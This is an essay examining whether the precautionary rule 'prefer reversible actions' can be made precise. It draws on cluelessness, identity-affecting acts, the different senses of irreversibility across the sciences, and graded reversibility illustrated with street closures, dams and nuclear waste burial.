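# Reversible Actions: Whether "Prefer What Can Be Undone" Can Be Made Precise

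## The rule "prefer reversible actions" and why no act can be wholly undone

According to the rule of reversibility, people who do not know how an act will turn out should prefer an act they can undo. Versions of the rule occur in environmental ethics, law and ordinary life. A family follows it, for example, by renting for a year in a new city before buying a house there. The reason for the rule is that people make mistakes, and a mistake usually does less harm when someone can undo it.

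Holmes Rolston III, a pioneer of environmental ethics, named the idea the "reversibility maxim". Rolston (1984), in *Just environmental business*, listed it among ten maxims that a naturalistic environmental ethic would set for companies. Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2025), in *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, quote the wording from a later book of his, which says people should leave an ecosystem in such a condition that they could, "if we later wish, put it back as it was". The maxim allows a forester to fell a stand of trees that will grow again, but it rules out disturbance that would prevent later people from restoring the old state if they wanted to.

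Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) contains a related idea. Where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", states may not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to put off cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. Read literally, the "or" means that the principle applies to irreversible damage even when it is slight. But its demand is modest, since it only removes an excuse for waiting. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* sets it beside a stronger statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers, officials and environmentalists drew up at the Wingspread conference in 1998. The Wingspread statement calls for precautions even before science has settled cause and effect, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity.

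American law has its own versions of this rule. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, Cass Sunstein (2008) cites the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to discuss any "irreversible and irretrievable commitments of resources" that a project would involve, and a San Francisco ordinance that closely follows the wording of the Rio Declaration.

The everyday rule, "if unsure, do what you can undo," is looser than any of these. It ranks options, whereas Rolston's maxim prohibits some of them and Principle 15 mostly pushes governments to act sooner. Each assumes that some acts can be undone and others cannot. Taken literally, though, undoing an act means undoing all its consequences. An act is strictly irreversible if this is impossible, and every act is strictly irreversible, including waiting to see.

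### Lost time

Part of the reason no act can be wholly undone is trivial. Sunstein points out that all losses are irreversible in one sense, because time is linear. If Jones plays tennis this afternoon when he could have worked, he never gets the afternoon back. If a company delays drilling for oil in Alaska for five years, people cannot have that oil during those years, whatever the company does later. The oil case is more awkward for the everyday rule, because cautious people usually recommend delay. Sunstein calls this sense of "irreversible" unhelpful and distinguishes two narrower conceptions of irreversible harm.

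A defender of the rule can concede all of this, because what matters is whether a lost afternoon has lasting effects, and it is natural to think that it usually has none. In 1973 the philosopher J. J. C. Smart compared remote consequences to the ripples from a stone dropped into a pond, which soon approach zero. G. E. Moore had suggested more hesitantly in 1903 that the further we go from the moment of choice, the more events depend on circumstances that are the same whichever option we took. If they were right, most acts would in effect undo themselves over time.

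### The driver who waits

The effects of an act do not fade, because small changes in timing can affect which people are conceived. In *Cluelessness*, the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves (2016) gives the example of someone who stops to help an old lady across the road, though an example with a bus would work just as well.

A bus driver sees a woman running for the stop and holds the doors for twenty seconds. This delays the thirty passengers and the drivers stuck behind the bus, so they catch different traffic lights, bump into different acquaintances, and get home at slightly different times. That night one passenger and his wife conceive a child, Anna. Greaves notes that a delay of even a few seconds is overwhelmingly likely to change which sperm fertilises the egg. If the driver had left on time, the couple would probably have had another child, say Ben, with a different half of his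 father's genes. Holding the doors was therefore an identity-affecting act, meaning one that changes which people will exist.

Anna grows up and has two children with a man who, in the history with Ben, would have had children with someone else. Those other children are never born. In *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects*, Derek Shiller says the number of people changed at least doubles each generation. At that rate, one changed person becomes 1,024 after ten generations, or a little under three centuries, and more than a million after twenty.

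The figures are too low at first because they leave out everyone whom Anna's family delays, introduces or hires, and too high later because lines of descent merge. A hundred generations back, a person's family tree has two to the hundredth power places, far more than the number of people then alive, so the same ancestors must fill many of them. The doubling still shows whether the effects grow or shrink. Moore and Smart expected the effects of a trivial act to shrink with distance, but its effects on which people exist grow until they reach nearly everybody.

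Suppose the driver regrets the delay and makes up the twenty seconds before the terminus. The bus is back on schedule, but the passengers who got off before it caught up are still twenty seconds late. Making up the time also has consequences of its own, since hurrying changes the evenings of the passengers who board later. Nothing the driver could do, that night or afterwards, would bring Ben into existence.

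Derek Parfit's non-identity problem, set out in chapter 16 of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), concerns choices that affect who comes to exist. If a choice made long ago determined who I am, I can hardly complain that it left me worse off, provided that my life is worth living, because I would not exist if the choice had been different. Parfit was concerned with harm, but the same fact is also a problem for the idea of reversal. Suppose a government repeals a policy after sixty years. Most of the people who would have lived under the old arrangements were never born, and most of those now alive owe their existence in part to the policy. Repeal may be an excellent idea, but it cannot restore the old course of events to people who do not exist.

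### Staying still

Doing nothing also has lasting effects. If the driver had kept to the timetable, the running woman would have taken the next bus, someone else would have had her seat, and Ben would have been conceived in place of Anna. Greaves makes the same observation about telling or not telling a white lie, and about moving or not moving one's hand. In each case, both options have effects that last for millennia.

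The hope is mistaken because the population of the year 2300 is not settled before the driver decides, so he cannot leave it alone by abstaining. Some philosophers have argued that, given these facts, anyone who thinks doing harm is worse than allowing it must try to do as little as possible (the "paralysis argument"). The claim here is weaker and harder to resist. Inaction is also strictly irreversible, so a rule against acts that nobody can wholly undo would rule out every option the driver has, including doing nothing.

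### Cluelessness

If trivial choices reshape the population of the distant future, we seem to have no justified view on whether an act's total long-run effects are better or worse than those of its alternatives. Philosophers call this condition cluelessness. The best-known statement of the worry is James Lenman's 2000 paper "Consequentialism and Cluelessness". Lenman imagines a bandit, Richard, who raids a village in what is now southern Germany around 100 BC and, on a whim, spares a pregnant woman named Angie. If Angie is an ancestor of Adolf Hitler, then Hitler's crimes are among the consequences of Richard's mercy.

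Lenman was arguing against consequentialism, the view that the goodness of an act's consequences determines whether it is right. *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* (2009), an MIT OpenCourseWare handout, summarizes his premise as the claim that the foreseeable consequences of many acts are a drop in the ocean of their total consequences. Greaves replies that the problem affects non-consequentialists too, because any plausible moral theory gives consequences some weight. The problem certainly applies to a rule about undoing consequences.

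Greaves uses a result from the theory of random walks to show that the good and bad unforeseen effects will not in fact cancel out. If each of *n* independent steps adds or subtracts one unit with equal probability, the expected distance from zero grows in proportion to the square root of *n*. It is about 80 units after 10,000 steps and about 800 after a million. So as the number of effects grows, more of them cancel, but the expected remainder still gets larger. Greaves concludes that nobody is ever justified in being much more than 50 per cent confident that one of two acts will in fact have the better total consequences.

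What rescues ordinary decisions is that we choose by expected value, in which each possible outcome counts in proportion to how likely we think it. Let E1 be a future in which some descendant of a passenger starts a war and E2 a future in which none does. Perhaps waiting leads to E1 and driving off leads to E2. Perhaps it is the other way round. The driver has no reason to think either pairing likelier, so he gives both the same probability *p*. Writing *V* for the value of a future, these possibilities add

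*p*[*V*(E1) − *V*(E2)] + *p*[*V*(E2) − *V*(E1)] = 0

to the difference in expected value between waiting and leaving. The war, terrible as it would be, drops out of his decision, and he can go on thinking about the woman running for the bus.

Lenman rejects this step because it relies on a principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to propositions that the evidence does not distinguish. That principle gives contradictory answers when one can divide up the possibilities in several ways. If all I know is that you will take a book from a shelf, indifference between "red" and "not red" gives red a probability of one half, while indifference among ten colours gives it one tenth. Greaves thinks that Lenman and many others make too much of the difficulty. In the bus case that seems right, because the two hypotheses are mirror images of each other and so form a natural division. Mason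 (2004), in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference*, concedes that we cannot defend the principle independently, but holds that practical reasoning of any kind would collapse without it.

Greaves calls such cases simple. The symmetry fails in the cases she calls complex, where we have some reasons to expect the long-run effects of one option to be better, other reasons to expect them to be worse, and no clear way of weighing the two sets. For example, a programme that cuts child mortality in a poor region will change the size and age of the population for generations. More people may mean more workers and more invention, or more pressure on land and water. There is evidence for each of these considerations, so a person who cannot weigh them is in a different position from one who has no evidence at all, and assigning equal probabilities would be arbitrary. Greaves finds the problem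 most pressing within effective altruism, the movement that tries to direct money and effort to where they do the most good. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that cluelessness is a worse problem than she allows.

When the driver's ignorance is simple, the strict irreversibility of his choice gives him no reason to be careful. In complex cases, the long-run effects bear on the choice, and the advice to keep things reversible until we know more is most tempting. But we still cannot use strict irreversibility to decide which option that advice favours, because the programme and its absence are both strictly irreversible.

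### What could the rule be tracking?

Shiller offers the best reason to think that the ripples-on-a-pond picture was partly right. If the world contains a great deal of genuine chance, any act leaves open an enormous number of futures. Shiller argues that the futures left open by a routine act are distributed, in their broad political and moral features, as if drawn at random from all the futures that were open before. Large random samples from one population resemble one another, so the futures that follow the driver's waiting should look, in outline, much like those that follow his leaving. Similarly, putting the three of diamonds on top of a deck before a fair shuffle doesn't change any card's chance of coming up first.

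Shiller measures the difference an act makes by its probability shift, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the probability of each outcome. A coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time differs from a fair one by a shift of 0.1. If buying one brand of cereal shifted the probability of a genocide in the next century by 0.02, its effects would be massive. He expects routine acts to produce only small shifts.

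The argument needs real chance in the laws of nature, which physics has not settled. It also needs the "as if at random" premise, which a sceptic could well reject for acts that push events in a consistent direction. Even if we grant both, the argument does not bring Ben back. Shiller allows that sparing Angie may have changed the chance that Hitler himself would be born without changing the chance of someone just like him. Which particular people exist remains as sensitive to our acts as Lenman thought, though the general outline of events may be much less so.

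Users of the rule seem to have had a looser kind of reversal in mind, one that restores the general features of a situation. Rolston presumably wanted the meadow back with its species and soil, not with the same individual beetles. The bus driver can restore the timetable, although he cannot restore the evening. Any owner understands the difference between letting a house and selling it, even though both change who will be alive in three hundred years. If every act is strictly irreversible, a strict reading of the rule condemns walking through the wood, clearing it and staying at home alike, so it gives no help in choosing between them.

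## What "irreversible" means in physics, medicine, economics and ecology

A usable rule needs a sense of "irreversible" that fits some acts and not others. In *The Concept of Irreversibility*, Manson (2007) distinguished the thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of the word before examining how writers on sustainable development and precaution use it. For each sense, he identified what it applies to and whether it only describes that thing or also partly evaluates it. The evaluation matters for a rule of choice because if "irreversible" already means something bad, "avoid the irreversible" comes close to "avoid the bad".

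### Physics

In thermodynamics, the science of heat and work, a process is irreversible if nothing can return both the system and its surroundings to their earlier states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thermodynamic Asymmetry in Time* gives the everyday examples of heat flowing from hot things to cold ones and the smell of coffee spreading through a room, neither of which ever runs backwards. Anyone can reheat a cold cup of coffee, but the microwave uses electricity, which permanently changes the cup's surroundings.

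Physicists track irreversibility with a quantity called entropy. When a body at absolute temperature *T* gives off a small amount of heat *Q*, its entropy falls by *Q*/*T*, and the receiver's entropy rises by *Q* divided by the receiver's temperature. Suppose a cup at 350 kelvin (about 77 °C) loses 100 joules to a room at 293 kelvin (20 °C). The cup's entropy falls by 0.286 joules per kelvin and the room's rises by 0.341, so the total rises by about 0.06. By the second law of thermodynamics, the total entropy of an isolated system never falls, so nobody can return both the cup and the room to their original states without changing something else.

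Buhr and colleagues describe the thermodynamic notion of irreversibility as a neutral scientific concept, and they quote a remark that complete reversibility "is not actually attainable in the real world". The concept applies equally to a cooling cup and a burning library. *Three Concepts of Irreversibility and Three Versions of the Second Law* distinguishes three meanings of the word within physics. Philosophers of physics, for instance, often call a process irreversible when the laws of a theory forbid its reverse.

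### Medicine

In medicine, an injury or disease is irreversible if the patient will not recover from it and no treatment can bring about recovery. Irreversibility therefore depends partly on what doctors can do. A scarred cornea meant permanent loss of sight in that eye until surgeons learned to transplant corneas. A transplant restores sight without restoring the original cornea, which is enough for most medical purposes.

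In medicine, calling a change irreversible usually implies that it is bad as well as permanent. Doctors may speak of irreversible lung damage, but they don't usually describe the immunity that follows measles as irreversible, although it normally lasts for life. The word can also be neutral, as when a surgeon tells a man that his vasectomy may be irreversible. Sunstein points out that losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible too, but that this is no reason to take special precautions against it.

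### Economics

Economists apply the word mainly to spending decisions. An investment is irreversible to the extent that its cost is sunk, meaning the investor cannot get the money back. Sunstein gives advertising and factory improvements as examples. Buying vehicles or office equipment is partly irreversible because they resell for less than they cost, while depositing money in a bank account is reversible. If a firm buys a van for $30,000 and could resell it next week for $24,000, a fifth of the purchase is irreversible.

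The economic sense is purely descriptive, since an excellent investment may be entirely sunk. It also has little to do with the physical state of the world. A firm can demolish its factory and return the site to grass, but it will not recover what it spent on the building.

A treatment that a doctor considers reversible can be irreversible in the economic sense. Healthcare Economist's *Irreversibility and Medical Treatment* summarizes a 2010 paper by Zivin and Neidell, in which a treatment counts as irreversible if taking it now alters how well later treatments work. Suppose an antibiotic cures a patient but leaves her carrying resistant bacteria. She has no irreversible injury, but the prescription was economically irreversible because the drug won't work against those bacteria if she needs it later. Sunstein's *Irreversibility* (2010), which extends his earlier analysis to public health,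 includes the overuse of antibiotics among the problems it covers.

### Lost flexibility and lost uniqueness

Sunstein's two conceptions of irreversible harm apply across these disciplines. One comes from environmental economics and concerns lost flexibility. He illustrates it with a 1974 paper by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, who imagined authorities deciding whether to keep a virgin redwood forest for recreation or open it to clear-cut logging. The authorities cannot yet assess the costs and benefits. If they allow logging now, anything they learn later will come too late to use, so it is worth paying something to wait. They would be paying for option value, the extra worth of keeping a choice open because one may know more when making it later.

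The other conception comes from environmental ethics and concerns the loss of something unique. When people call the extinction of a tiger species irreversible, Sunstein argues, they mean that it is permanent and that nothing else could take the tiger's place. He calls such goods incommensurable with money, meaning that we do not value a species in the way we value a sum of money, so a cash equivalent leaves something out. They are not infinitely valuable, since people spend limited sums on protecting species and even on seeing their friends. A wild river is also irreplaceable if people value it for its origins and history, because an artificial channel carrying the same water would not share them.

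The conceptions give different results if we alter the redwood case slightly. Suppose the authorities have learned all they will about visitors, timber prices and soil. Waiting can no longer improve the decision, so the option value of waiting is zero, but the trees are still irreplaceable. Now suppose the hillside is an ordinary pine plantation and next year's timber price is uncertain. An owner who fells the pines this year cannot sell them at next year's price, so leaving them standing has option value, even though the pines are replaceable.

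The two conceptions also lead to different advice. Concern for flexibility supports what Sunstein calls an "irreversibility premium", a willingness to spend more on precaution. In his view, concern for uniqueness supports no particular policy, only the right way of thinking about the loss. He assigns climate change to the flexibility conception and extinction to the uniqueness one. This division seems too neat to me, since he also notes that warming may wipe out a significant share of the world's species, and a surviving species may have uses that nobody has discovered yet.

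In 1989 Stephen Breyer, then a US federal appeals judge, considered whether courts should halt projects that agencies had approved without a proper environmental review. He argued that the law exists to stop officials from making uninformed decisions, and that officials are less likely to abandon a nearly complete project than one they have just started. Sunstein finds both conceptions of irreversibility in the ruling, because the case involved a pristine area that might be lost for ever and because a review that comes after the building work has little effect on the outcome. An agency could physically pull down a half-built road, but people's reluctance to do so may be enough to make the decision irreversible in practice.

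Uniqueness is also a difficult test, because every object is unique if we describe it closely enough. On that reading any breakage is an irreversible loss, just as it is under strict irreversibility. Pols and Romijn (2017), in *Evaluating irreversible social harms*, discuss someone who breaks a friend's snail tongs and buys a new pair. The new pair replaces the old one because most people value tongs only for the job they do. A sacred grove is different because the community values that particular grove, and planting another elsewhere does not replace it. Whether a loss is irreversible in this sense therefore depends on how the people who suffer it value what they lost. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, adds that outsiders may never know whether a remedy is enough, which makes the test awkward for a court or regulator to apply.

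### Ecology and climate science

Research on human-caused environmental change often relies on the idea of irreversibility without explicitly defining it. In a systematic review of this research, Buhr and colleagues screened 996 articles in full and found 91, published between 1997 and 2023, in which irreversibility or reversibility played a substantial role. Of those 91, 68 (74.7 per cent) gave no explicit definition, although more than half of the 91 used one of the notions as a main criterion or category.

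The finding is less damning than it looks. The reviewers concede that specialists may not need to define a term their colleagues already understand. They also searched only for "reversible", "irreversible" and related words, so they missed papers that discuss the same thing as "recovery" or "irretrievable" loss. But readers outside the specialty don't share that understanding of the term, and about a quarter of the 91 articles included a warning or a call for urgency.

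Where the meaning was clear, the reviewers found two uses. Relative irreversibility applies on a stated scale of time or space, so a change may be irreversible within a century but reversible over ten thousand years. Categorical irreversibility applies to terminal events, after which no return is possible. Extinction is the clearest case, although the reviewers mention that proponents of "de-extinction" claim they can reverse even that. The review also counts severe water pollution as categorical, which is odd, since people have cleaned up some very dirty rivers.

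Definitions of "irreversible" can conflict even when applied to the same system. Suppose a lake turns murky when phosphorus from fertilizer rises above 60 units, and clears again only when it falls below 20. Scientists call this lag hysteresis. The climate scientist Tim Lenton, in a 2014 definition that the review quotes, calls a change irreversible if the system does not recover once the pressure drops back below the tipping point. The lake's change meets that definition, because the water is still murky at 59 units. Other ecologists reserve the word for systems that would not recover however far the pressure fell, so they would call the lake only hysteretic. A farmer deciding whether to cut back on fertilizer could therefore hear "irreversible" from one expert and "reversible" from another, even though both agree on how the lake behaves.

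#### The IPCC's two definitions

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, changed its definition of "irreversible" between its fifth and sixth assessment reports (AR5 and AR6). The AR5 glossary calls a disturbed state irreversible if natural recovery would take substantially longer than the system took to reach that state. AR6 calls it irreversible if recovery takes "substantially longer than the time scale of interest". AR5 also mentions a time scale of interest, which it sets at centuries to millennia, but does not compare the recovery time with it.

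Suppose a mountain glacier melts away in 100 years and would need 600 years to regrow if the climate returned to its former state. For a valley council planning its water supply for the next 50 years, the loss is irreversible under the AR6 definition, because 600 years is far longer than 50. For a geologist studying the last hundred thousand years, the same loss is reversible. At a time scale of 400 years, the classification is unclear because the IPCC does not specify how much longer counts as "substantially longer".

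Under AR5 the comparison is between 600 years and 100, so the loss is irreversible for both of them. If the glacier had instead taken 600 years to melt, the loss would no longer count as irreversible under AR5, although the council would face the same six centuries without ice. The AR6 definition seems better for anyone who has to live in the valley, but it requires somebody to choose *T*. Buhr and colleagues argue that this choice should be open to democratic deliberation. Two influential studies of climate tipping points in their sample distinguish a "political" horizon of less than a century from an "ethical" one of 1,000 or 10,000 years.

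A long time scale can also hide losses along the way. If an insect lives only in the glacier's meltwater, it will die out long before the ice returns. The reviewers argue more generally that calling deglaciation reversible on a geological scale implicitly treats the species that disappear in the meantime as dispensable.

Both IPCC definitions count only recovery through natural processes. If engineers could rebuild the glacier in 30 years with artificial snow, its loss would still be irreversible by either definition. These definitions may suit a report about how the climate behaves, but they leave out what people can undo, which is what the everyday rule is about.

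#### A word that describes and evaluates

Buhr and colleagues conclude that "irreversible", as environmental researchers use it, has become what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates. "Cruel" is a standard example, since calling a man cruel describes his behavior and condemns it. Likewise, when a paper calls an ice sheet's decline irreversible, it usually implies that the decline is bad and that someone should act. The reviewers add that the word sometimes serves mainly as a warning.

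They are probably right about the usage, but "irreversible" is less closely tied to condemnation than "cruel" is. Pols and Romijn treat education as an irreversible change that benefits people, and the phrase "irreversible improvement" makes sense. Much of the condemnation the word carries in environmental writing may come from the subject matter, since writers there mostly apply it to dying reefs and melting ice.

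### Which senses can support a rule

Every option is irreversible in the thermodynamic sense, so that sense cannot support a rule for choosing between them. The medical and environmental senses apply only to some changes, but where they already imply harm, a rule against irreversible changes becomes a rule against lasting harm. That rule is sensible, mainly because of the harm it aims to prevent. Sunstein observes that a tiny permanent change in global temperature would not justify expensive precautions if it did little damage. On this reading, irreversibility makes a serious loss worse but does not make a trivial loss serious.

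Categorical irreversibility could support a strong presumption against causing extinctions, but it doesn't help with the great majority of decisions, which risk no terminal event. The relative sense applies much more widely. It can sort options once someone has fixed a time scale, though it gives no reason to choose fifty years or five thousand. Uniqueness gives people reasons to protect particular things, but it cannot by itself rank two options that would each destroy something irreplaceable.

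Lost flexibility is the best candidate for a general rule. It comes in degrees, does not assume that the outcome is bad, and applies to private purchases as well as to forests. But money that a country spends on cutting emissions cannot be recovered, so both acting and waiting may reduce flexibility. People also sometimes want less flexibility. Sunstein gives the example of Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast so that he could not steer towards the Sirens, and suggests that a constitution works in a similar way.

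Other reasons to avoid irreversible loss have nothing to do with flexibility. *Irreversible loss* (2022), a chapter in a handbook of intergenerational ethics, defends keeping options open as prudent, but it also argues that people have reason to care whether some goods outlast them, and that they may owe it to later generations to preserve those goods. Someone who knew exactly what the future held would have no use for options but could still have both of these reasons to spare the redwoods.

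## Degrees of reversibility: what is restored, how fast, at what cost and by whom

Because flexibility comes in degrees, a rule built on it needs a finer question than "can this be undone?" If a town closes a street to cars for a trial, the council will call the closure reversible, since workers can lift the barriers in an afternoon. A shopkeeper who went bankrupt during the trial will disagree. Both may be right, because they have different things in mind, and to find out we would have to get each of them to specify five points:

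1. Which variable has to return. It might be the traffic, the number of shops or one shopkeeper's income.
2. How close to its old value it has to come.
3. By when.
4. At what cost.
5. By whose effort.

"The closure is reversible" leaves open what can be restored, how closely, how fast, at what cost and by whom. Someone could check a claim that specifies all five, such as "The council can bring traffic back to within 5 per cent of its old level in a year, for $20,000."

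Articles on environmental change specify some of these points more often than others. Of the 91 articles that Buhr and colleagues reviewed, 54.9 per cent gave a time scale in decades, centuries or millennia, while 18.7 per cent gave none or left it vague. The area was clear in 87.9 per cent. Area is part of the choice of variable, and it can affect whether something counts as restored, since cars that disappear from one street may have moved to the next.

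### The residual effect

How close a variable comes to its old value is easiest to state as a fraction. The idea comes from a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* (MichaelA, 2023). MichaelA asks how much of our counterfactual impact would remain if we moved a variable from *x* to *y*, later regretted it and changed our behaviour accordingly. This is a more useful question than whether the change is strictly irreversible. Counterfactual impact is the difference between the result and what would have happened without the act, which may differ from how things stood beforehand.

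Let *B*(*t*) be the value that the variable would have had at time *t* without the act. Let *V*(*t*) be its value after the act and after the best reversal that a given agent can manage within a given cost, where the best reversal is the one that brings *V*(*t*) closest to *B*(*t*). Let *D* be the initial difference, which we measure when the reversal begins. Then

residual effect = |*V*(*t*) − *B*(*t*)| / |*D*|

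A residual effect of 0 means the reversal worked completely, and 1 (or 100 per cent) means it achieved nothing. The figure can exceed 1 if the effect keeps growing despite the attempt to reverse it.

In the street example, using invented figures, the council closes the street to cars for six months, and traffic falls by 8,000 vehicles a day. A month after the street reopens, traffic is still 2,000 vehicles a day lower than it would have been without the closure, because some drivers have got used to another route. The residual effect is therefore 2,000/8,000, or 25 per cent. After a year those drivers have returned, and the residual effect on traffic is zero.

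Four shops closed during the trial, and three are still missing a year after the reopening, so the residual effect on the number of shops is 75 per cent.

The closure also changed which people exist, because some children were conceived as a result of it. On that variable, the residual effect is 100 per cent at every date, however much is spent on reversing the closure.

The *number* of children might be the same as it would have been without the act. A variable that counts children can therefore show no residual effect while one that records which children they are shows a total effect, and the same goes for shops, trees or jobs. This means people can make an act look reversible by describing its effects coarsely enough, or permanent by describing them finely enough. It helps to name the variables before the act, to choose ones that the people affected care about, and to report them separately.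 Averaging the street's 0 per cent and 75 per cent to get 37.5 per cent assumes that traffic and shops matter equally.

The fraction can't be calculated when an effect arrives late. A builder who fits asbestos makes nobody ill that year, so the initial difference in illness is zero and we cannot divide by it. In such cases we need a variable that responds sooner, such as how much asbestos dust the occupants breathe in.

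### Effects that fade and effects that someone undoes

MichaelA describes two routes to reversibility. Some effects fade unaided once people stop sustaining them, and others disappear only if someone actively undoes them.

An act's effect can fade in two ways. The variable may drift back to its old value, as traffic did on the reopened street. Or it may stay where the act put it, but would by then have moved at least part of the way there without the act. Suppose that one of the three missing shops was already failing before the trial and would have shut within the year anyway. After that year, the street still has three fewer shops than before the trial, but the trial accounts for only two of the losses, so the residual effect falls from 75 to 50 per cent.

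In MichaelA's own example, campaigners draw politicians' attention to an issue because they think this is 60 per cent likely to do good, 20 per cent likely to make little difference and 20 per cent likely to do harm. They later decide that it did harm, and they stop. The politicians may then turn to other business, or they may stay interested, though some of that interest would probably have come later without the campaign. He imagines a graph with three lines, showing attention without a campaign, with a lasting campaign, and with a campaign that stops. The third line starts along the second and gradually falls towards the first. The residual effect is the gap that remains between the third line and the first, as a share of the gap on the day the campaigners stopped.

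They could also try to undo the effect actively, for example by going back to the people they had persuaded and explaining why they had changed their minds. In a quickly written post, MichaelA guesses that this matters less than fading, because the ways of doing it that he could think of either seemed unlikely to achieve much or would require dubious conduct such as misleading people. This seems plausible for ideas, which are hard to take back. It is less plausible for concrete structures, since a wall lasts a long time if left alone but a crew can demolish it in a morning.

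Active reversal costs money, and the last part of it usually costs the most. In the talk *Persistence and reversibility of wild animal welfare interventions*, Eckerström Liedholm points out that it may be best to reverse an effect only partly when effort has diminishing returns. Suppose that reopening the street leaves three shops missing, that $60,000 in rent relief would bring back one of them, and that a second would take a further $200,000. The third owner has retired and will not return for any sum. If the council values a shop on the street at $100,000, it should pay for only the first, leaving a residual effect of 50 per cent. The closure could be reversed further, but bringing back the second shop would cost twice what it is worth to the council.

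Eckerström Liedholm argues that, besides preserving option value, reversible actions reassure decision-makers and the public that no one is acting recklessly. Both reasons favour effects that someone can undo, but they don't clearly favour effects that fade on their own, because good effects fade too. A cycle lane in cheap paint that wears off by spring is highly reversible but not much use to cyclists. A cautious council should want a lane that lasts as long as people like it and can be removed cheaply when they don't. Fading does have the advantage of working even if nobody is in a position to act.

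### Reversible by whom

MichaelA's question uses "we" for those who move the variable, those who come to regret it, and those who adjust their behaviour. In many real cases these are different people.

*Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value*, a 2017 essay he recommends, treats reversibility as a property of the move from one state to another. For example, an apolitical movement has the option of becoming political. If it does so, it gives up that option but may gain the option of going back, and how much it gains depends on how reversible the move was. The example also shows why it matters who would do the reversing. The movement's leaders can announce next year that they are apolitical again, but regaining its old reputation depends on outsiders, who may not believe them.

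To reverse something, an agent needs the ability, the legal authority and the will. Authority is easy to overlook. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Reversibility and Retrievability (R&R) for the Deep Disposal of High-Level Radioactive Waste* (2011) describes how the US Department of Energy tried to abandon its planned nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain, Nevada. In March 2010 the department asked to withdraw its licence application. The mountain held no waste, so there was almost nothing physical to undo. But a licensing board refused the request, ruling that once the regulator had accepted an application for review, a 1982 law required a formal decision on its merits. The regulator was still reviewing that refusal when the report was published in December 2011.

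A council can be less likely to want to reverse a decision than to have the means or the legal power to do so. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that next year's council will have the money and workers to reopen the street, an 80 per cent chance that it will have the legal power if so, and a 25 per cent chance that a majority will want to do it given both. The chance of reopening is then 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.25, or 18 per cent. Reopening would cut the residual effect on traffic to zero within a year, and otherwise the effect would stay at 100 per cent, so the expected residual effect before the trial starts is 82 per cent, even though the barriers can be removed in an afternoon. A planner who promises that "we can always reopen it" is describing only the best that a willing council could do. A motorist with no vote in the town has almost no power to reverse the closure.

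Giving more people the power to reverse something is not always an improvement. One possible objection the agency lists to making buried waste easier to recover is that irresponsible people might try to dig it up during political turmoil.

### Reversible for whom

The fifth specification concerns the person who does the reversing. Another question is who gets back what they lost.

Suppose an ambulance has to take a longer route because the street is closed, and a woman dies as a result. A month later someone else moves into her flat. The street's population is back to its old value, so the closure has no residual effect on population, but no later policy can undo the woman's death.

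The shops raise the same problem less starkly. Three of the four were missing after a year, so one space must have filled again. If a newcomer filled it with a phone-repair business, the street has recovered a quarter of its loss, but the four original owners have recovered nothing. Whether a restoration comes soon enough also depends on the person. If a council restores a park after fifteen years, that may be quick enough for the neighbourhood but too late for a resident who was 85 when it was bulldozed, or for a child who has grown up without it.

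A rule against causing anyone a lasting loss would forbid closing the street. It would also forbid keeping it open, because cars kill pedestrians, and those deaths are just as final. So we can't reject an act just because it causes someone a permanent loss, but we can use such losses to identify the people whom a later reversal won't help. If the council promises to reopen the street should the closure go wrong, that may help the drivers, but it won't help the woman in the ambulance.

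### People who depend on the change

Undoing an action soon afterwards can remedy the harm it did, but undoing it much later can cause new harm. Suppose a government dams a valley and moves 500 villagers out. Two years later it could drain the reservoir and let them go home. Sixty years later, 400 of them have died, and a town of 6,000 people has grown up on the shore, with a fishing fleet and hotels that depend on the water. Draining the reservoir would now put far more people out of their homes than it would return to theirs.

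Some of the townspeople have a claim because they owe their livelihoods to the dam, and they bought boats and took out mortgages on the assumption that the lake would stay. The strength of this claim depends on what they had reason to expect. A café owner who put tables on the closed street after reading that the trial would end in June has little to complain about in July, but she would have a good case for compensation if the council had called the closure permanent. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency recommends that the authorities discuss in advance how a decision might be reversed, partly because people may see an improvised reversal as arbitrary and lose trust in whoever ordered it. Announcing an end date similarly keeps people from relying on the new arrangement as though it would last.

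Other townspeople owe their existence to the dam, because their parents met in the town. Their claim is harder to state, because draining the lake won't end their existence, and owing one's existence to an act doesn't oblige anyone to defend it. The villagers' grandchildren, conceived where their families resettled, probably owe their existence to the dam too, and some of them may want the valley back.

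These people have no earlier position to return to, whereas a surviving villager can in principle recover something like the life she had. A man whose parents met at the fish market would not exist without the dam, so there is no baseline value to use in the formula for the residual effect on his welfare. Draining the lake restores nothing for him. It is a new act that takes away his home and his work, and it needs the same justification as any other act that did so.

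The claim of people born since the change can be outweighed, and a government can often meet it by paying for new homes and new work. The surviving villagers have claims too. So a bad government can't protect a policy from reversal merely by keeping it in place until its beneficiaries are born. But the losses of everyone who has come to depend on the change do count against reversing it, and they may keep growing even while better machines make it cheaper to take down the dam.

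### A graded scale for buried nuclear waste

The nuclear industry has had to divide reversibility into degrees, which most people who use the word "reversible" never do. Spent fuel and other high-level waste stay dangerous for many thousands of years, and the most widely adopted plan is to bury them several hundred metres down in stable rock. People near a proposed site often ask whether anyone could get the waste out again. Between 2007 and 2011 the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body, ran a project on this question with 15 countries, the European Commission and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

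The project distinguished reversibility, the ability in principle to reverse or reconsider decisions taken while a repository is being developed, from retrievability, the ability in principle to recover the waste once it is in place. The agency then described the R-scale, a set of six stages in the life of a waste package.

| Stage | Where the waste is | What it takes to get it back | What keeps people safe |
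|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | In a store, before disposal | Nothing unusual, since the store's design allows for removal | The container, plus active management and security |
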